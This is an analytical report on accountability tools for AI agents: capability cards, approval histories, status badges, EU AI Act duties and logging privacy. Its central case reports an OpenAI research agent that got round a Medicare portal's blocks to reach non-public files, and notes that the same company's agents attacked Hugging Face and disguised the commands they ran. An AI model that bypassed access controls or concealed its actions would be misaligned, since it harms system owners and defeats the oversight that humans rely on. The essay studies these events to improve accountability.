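These results suggest that operators need a clearer signal, but they can't show that a badge would provide it. The study was exploratory, and no group used the same agent with and without a badge. Participants were also busy designing the agent, unlike ordinary operators. But they watched only one agent for a short time, whereas an operator might have several running in the background while doing other work.

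*AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight people on questions about records of an agent's research work, using either a new interface or an existing dashboard. They answered 93% correctly with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard (*p* = 0.031; a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two were equally good). But the interfaces differed in many ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to a status indicator. The participants were also answering set questions, whereas an operator has to notice changes without being asked about them.

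Grella's status display gives each of its 12 states a different pattern of movement, so people can recognise a state without reading. Most agents that run in a terminal have much simpler displays. In a survey of such tools in August 2026, Grella found that OpenAI's Codex used the same spinning symbol for "working", "waiting" and "thinking", and only the text beside it differed. Nobody has yet tested Grella's patterns on users, so we don't know whether they work better.

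Grella proposes comparing the display with an ordinary spinner, with and without text labels, both at first sight and after practice. This comparison would show whether people understand the patterns. To learn whether people notice the patterns, researchers would have to give operators other work, change the badge at set moments, and record who responds and how quickly.

### Indicators on other devices

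Studies of lights on other devices give some idea of what to expect. The largest that Grella cites, Kunchay and Abdullah (2021), tested whether people understand the coloured and moving lights that smart speakers use to show that they are listening, processing a request or holding a message. The 1,006 users correctly identified only about 37% of the light patterns.

This is a strong warning against badges that rely on colour or movement alone. Trained operators would probably have less difficulty, because a company can teach its staff what five symbols mean, whereas few people study the manual for a speaker. A badge can also include words. But training only helps operators understand the badge, and they can still fail to look at the screen.

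A very small indicator may also have too few patterns that people can tell apart. Harrison and colleagues (2012) designed 24 ways for a single light to blink or fade, to represent 11 states of a device. People could reliably distinguish only five groups of states, and none of the 24 patterns worked well for "unable". An operator would particularly want to recognise that state because it is close to "blocked". Training might help people distinguish a few more patterns, but a text label is simpler.

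Movement can also mislead. Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2017) surveyed people about a strip of lights on a self-driving car that moved in different directions to show what the car was about to do. Respondents took the direction to mean the opposite of what the designers intended. Operators could learn the right meaning, but someone covering for the finance manager during a holiday might not have learned it.

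The most encouraging result comes from Baraka and Veloso (2018), who fitted a mobile robot with lights that showed its progress and signaled when it was interrupted or needed help. In a test with videos, the lights improved people's accuracy in judging the robot's state by 19 percentage points. In a field experiment, they more than doubled how often bystanders helped the robot. An "approval needed" badge also signals a need for one specific thing from a person. But a robot stuck in a corridor is hard to overlook, and the bystanders weren't receiving dozens of such requests a day.

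Aviation suggests a way to keep frequent signals from losing their effect. Grella cites 1981 American design guidelines by three aircraft manufacturers that call for a quiet, dark flight deck when everything is working normally, so that any light means something needs attention. LimeCloud applies much the same idea to agents. Only a few states, such as a failure, a request for approval or a long silence, should draw the user's attention, while ordinary work stays visible but calm. These are design principles, not test results. Pilots also sit in front of their instruments, while the finance manager may be in another program or room, so an urgent request would also need to reach her as a message.

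Some operators can't use a visual badge. Grella acknowledges that the moving display is useless to operators who rely on screen readers, which either skip it or read out the names of its symbols. These operators need software that announces each change of state once, in words.

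## When these records make someone answerable

Suppose the finance manager approves a 740-euro payment that turns out to be fraudulent. Even if the company has an accurate card, a complete approval history and a correct badge, there may be nobody who has to explain the loss.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum, which can be a manager, an auditor, a court or a parliamentary committee, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as bad publicity.

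At the invoice company, the finance manager answers to the finance director for the payments she approves, and the finance director answers to the board for the 500-euro limit. The agent can't be answerable in this way. It can produce an explanation of a payment, but nobody can meaningfully fine or dismiss it, so the records have to lead to a person or an organisation. Flanagan considers help with liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds the budget for a trip, knowing who was involved, what authority they had and what they did should make it easier to settle who pays.

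Chan and colleagues compare visibility into agents with older ways of supervising people who act for others. Shareholders, for example, get audits and company reports, but can also sometimes dismiss the management. Citizens can vote as well as request government records. An audit report would be much less useful to shareholders who couldn't act on it.

### From a record to a consequence

The argument that records produce accountability needs four premises. A record of the action must exist, it must be true, someone with power over the actor must read it, and consequences must follow if the conduct was wrong.

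| Premise | What the three tools can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The record exists | The card states the limits; the history covers approvals and standing rules | Logging of everything else the agent did |
| It is true | Hashes expose later changes to the history | Independent evidence, such as a bank statement |
| Someone with power reads it | The card names the people responsible; a badge can prompt the operator to look | A duty to read it, time to do so, and a reader outside the team |
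| Consequences follow | Nothing | Employment rules, contracts and law |

A runtime badge helps least in holding someone answerable, because it shows only the agent's current status, and earlier statuses are lost unless software stores each change. An agent can also falsify the record. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR found some transcripts in which OpenAI's agents had disguised the commands they ran.

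These tools help the operator more than they help a forum that could hold the operator to account. The finance manager sees the approval history every day, but it mostly records her own decisions, so if nobody else reads it, she alone judges her conduct.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had records of what the agent had done, so the case tests the argument behind capability cards and runtime badges. It isn't a direct test of either, because the agent was an experimental internal system.

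Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the blocks. Without an account or password, the agent sent instructions through the portal's public reporting page and made the server carry them out. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

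Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. Together with the prime minister's dates, they give this timeline:

| Stage | Time taken | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the access on 18 June (19 June in Australia) to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 55 days | OpenAI began the review that found it only after another incident in July |
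| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted a fuller account before it gave notice |
| From the email to the first time anyone at the agency read it | About 36 hours | Services Australia, which runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | Nine days | The agency's security staff were first confirming and investigating the fault |

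In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack led OpenAI to review billions of past training and evaluation runs, where it found the Medicare access. OpenAI therefore had the relevant record for weeks before anyone recognised what it contained.

Australian systems hadn't detected the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. The government later released its rapid review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public can't tell from the review whether the portal's own logs recorded the access.

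OpenAI's staff then sent the notice to an address meant for public tip-offs. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also meant to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. Citing the Guardian, the blog adds that Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

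For at least four weeks, the people who knew about the access worked for the company whose conduct was in question, and those who could impose consequences found out much later. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but the government received no formal notice then.

The notice also contained a serious error or omission. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, but in late September, according to Anews, the company said that it had. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an agency needs to know quickly about exposed passwords so that it can change them. The four-week wait still didn't produce a correct account, although there is a reasonable case for waiting until the facts are clear.

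The committee hearing on 6 October met most of Bovens's requirements. OpenAI had to explain itself, elected members could question it, and Kwon accepted that the response had fallen short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. OpenAI also apologised in writing in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

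OpenAI has faced bad publicity but no formal consequences. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the access broke no current law and OpenAI is not expected to face penalties. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation, and neither police nor a court had tested the view that the access was legal.

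On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This creates no duty yet and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and companies that report in time would probably get some protection from them, according to HeadTopics. That protection would weaken the consequences of a breach, but without it a company that finds one in its own records has a reason to keep quiet.

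When another agent later breached a New South Wales government system, OpenAI notified the state within 48 hours, compared with 84 days for Medicare. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run, and that an alarm goes off when one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI already had records in June, so the faster notification probably came from checking them sooner and from a firmer rule about telling people. But this is only one case, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time.

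The three tools would have helped unevenly. A card could have listed a person responsible for the agent and a rule against working around a refusal, and an enforcement point might have blocked some attempts. An approval history would have been empty if the agent never asked anyone before acting, and a badge would probably have read "running" throughout.

Companies still do most of the reading of their own records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That may well be right, but a committee can't check it without independent access to the transcripts or the search method.

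### Blame for the person who clicked

In the Medicare case, a senior executive answered for the whole company. An approval history makes it easier to hold an individual employee answerable instead, because it puts one employee's name beside each decision.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect its occupants. Blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Public attention centred on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left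 them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

The finance manager could end up in a similar position. Suppose the fraudulent payment was her 58th request of the day, and the agent's summary made it look routine. The approval history would show "approved, finance manager, 17:42". The company could discipline her without changing the summaries or the number of requests. Because even fresh reviewers approve many actions they should refuse, the next manager would probably make the same mistake.

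But the same history can also support her defense. A stored copy of her screen would show the misleading summary, and the earlier entries show she had already dealt with 57 requests. The investigator would then have reason to question whoever set the threshold that produced so many requests and whoever designed the summaries. The card would show that the finance director gave the agent its authority.

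This reply is convincing only when the company has stored those details and the manager can use them. An entry with only a name, a decision and a time supports the case against her and offers almost nothing in her defence. The company also controls the history, and the entries that help her are the ones most likely to embarrass it. Even a full record can mislead. An approval after four seconds looks careless, but perhaps nothing on the screen needed more time.

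A company could reduce the danger by giving approvers the full record of their own decisions before any disciplinary meeting. It could also add a "not enough information" button to each request. An approver could then refuse a payment without claiming it was wrong, and repeated use of the button would create a record that the request screen was inadequate.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires some of these practices, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring, for assessing people's creditworthiness and for some safety functions in products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that only pays supplier invoices probably would not.

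Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. A company that builds its own hiring agent may be both.

| Article | Duty | What the three tools could contribute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | The approval history | Relevant events that never produced a request |
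| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override or stop it | The card explains its limits; the badge shows its state | A working stop control, and overseers who notice errors |
| 19 | The provider must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months | A stored approval history | The rest of the log |
| 26 | The deployer must assign competent, trained people with authority to oversee the system, monitor its operation, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The card names the overseer; the history records her decisions | Her training and support, and someone who actually monitors and reports |

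The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts.

None of the four articles requires a card, an approval history or a badge by name, and having all three wouldn't be enough to comply. Together with a full activity log and a reliable way to stop the agent, they could supply much of the evidence of compliance. Article 14 is the hardest to satisfy with records because it explicitly mentions automation bias, which an approval history can't rule out. Article 26 strengthens the finance manager's defence in principle, because an employer that gives an overseer no training or support has breached its own duty.

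The Act doesn't specify how detailed the evidence of oversight must be. *Article 14 at runtime*, an opinion piece by a contributor to Futurium, the European Commission's discussion site, argues that an organisation running agents needs to record a decision and a reason for every consequential action. Its example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action can look harmless alone, but in sequence they could export a company's data and destroy the original.

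The post has no legal authority, and it promotes an open-source tool that produces this kind of evidence. It also treats Article 14 of the Act as a duty on deployers, but that article's design requirements apply to providers, and deployers' duties are in Article 26.

In the comments, Remy Wehrung replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions together. He wanted organisations to justify each permission they grant, and warned that checking every action could turn into permanent suspicion. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that banks already use software to score every transaction and refer only a small share to people. He also argued that outsiders can't check a company's justification without evidence of what the agent did with its permissions.

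Their positions are compatible. The invoice agent's card meets only part of what Wehrung asks for, because it records that the finance director granted the authority on 1 October but not why. Adding a field for the reason would take little work, and an auditor would then know what to ask about.

### What the logs reveal about people

A log that can be used to hold a company to account also exposes private information about people who did nothing wrong. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals much more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. If several services can link the agent's activity to the same user, they can combine their information about that person.

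Employees lose privacy as well. The finance manager's approval history shows when she was at her desk, how long she spent on each payment and how often she refused. The company may have collected this data to investigate fraud, but a manager could easily use it to rank staff by speed, which would reward people for approving without reading.

Deployers can in principle see everything that goes into an agent, but they may choose not to collect or store it, as Chan and colleagues point out. The 2024 proposals would also limit who may see the logs and how long deployers keep them. Flanagan notes that a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. For example, a supplier could receive proof that the invoice agent may pay 480 euros, while the company withholds the finance director's name unless there is a dispute.

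Limits on retention are harder to set, because nobody knows in advance when someone will need a record. If OpenAI had deleted its run records after 30 days, its August review would have had none from June. Keeping them for six months would have been enough in that case. But The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is now reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025, about 11 months before the hearing. The delay could be even longer for a hiring agent, because bias may become visible only across many decisions, as Chan and colleagues point out.

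A company could keep full records for a short time, then keep only the action, the rule or approver behind it, and the result. This would protect suppliers' and users' details, but it would also remove the stored screens, which are the finance manager's best defence if someone blames her. The company should therefore keep those screens for as long as it could still discipline her over the payment.
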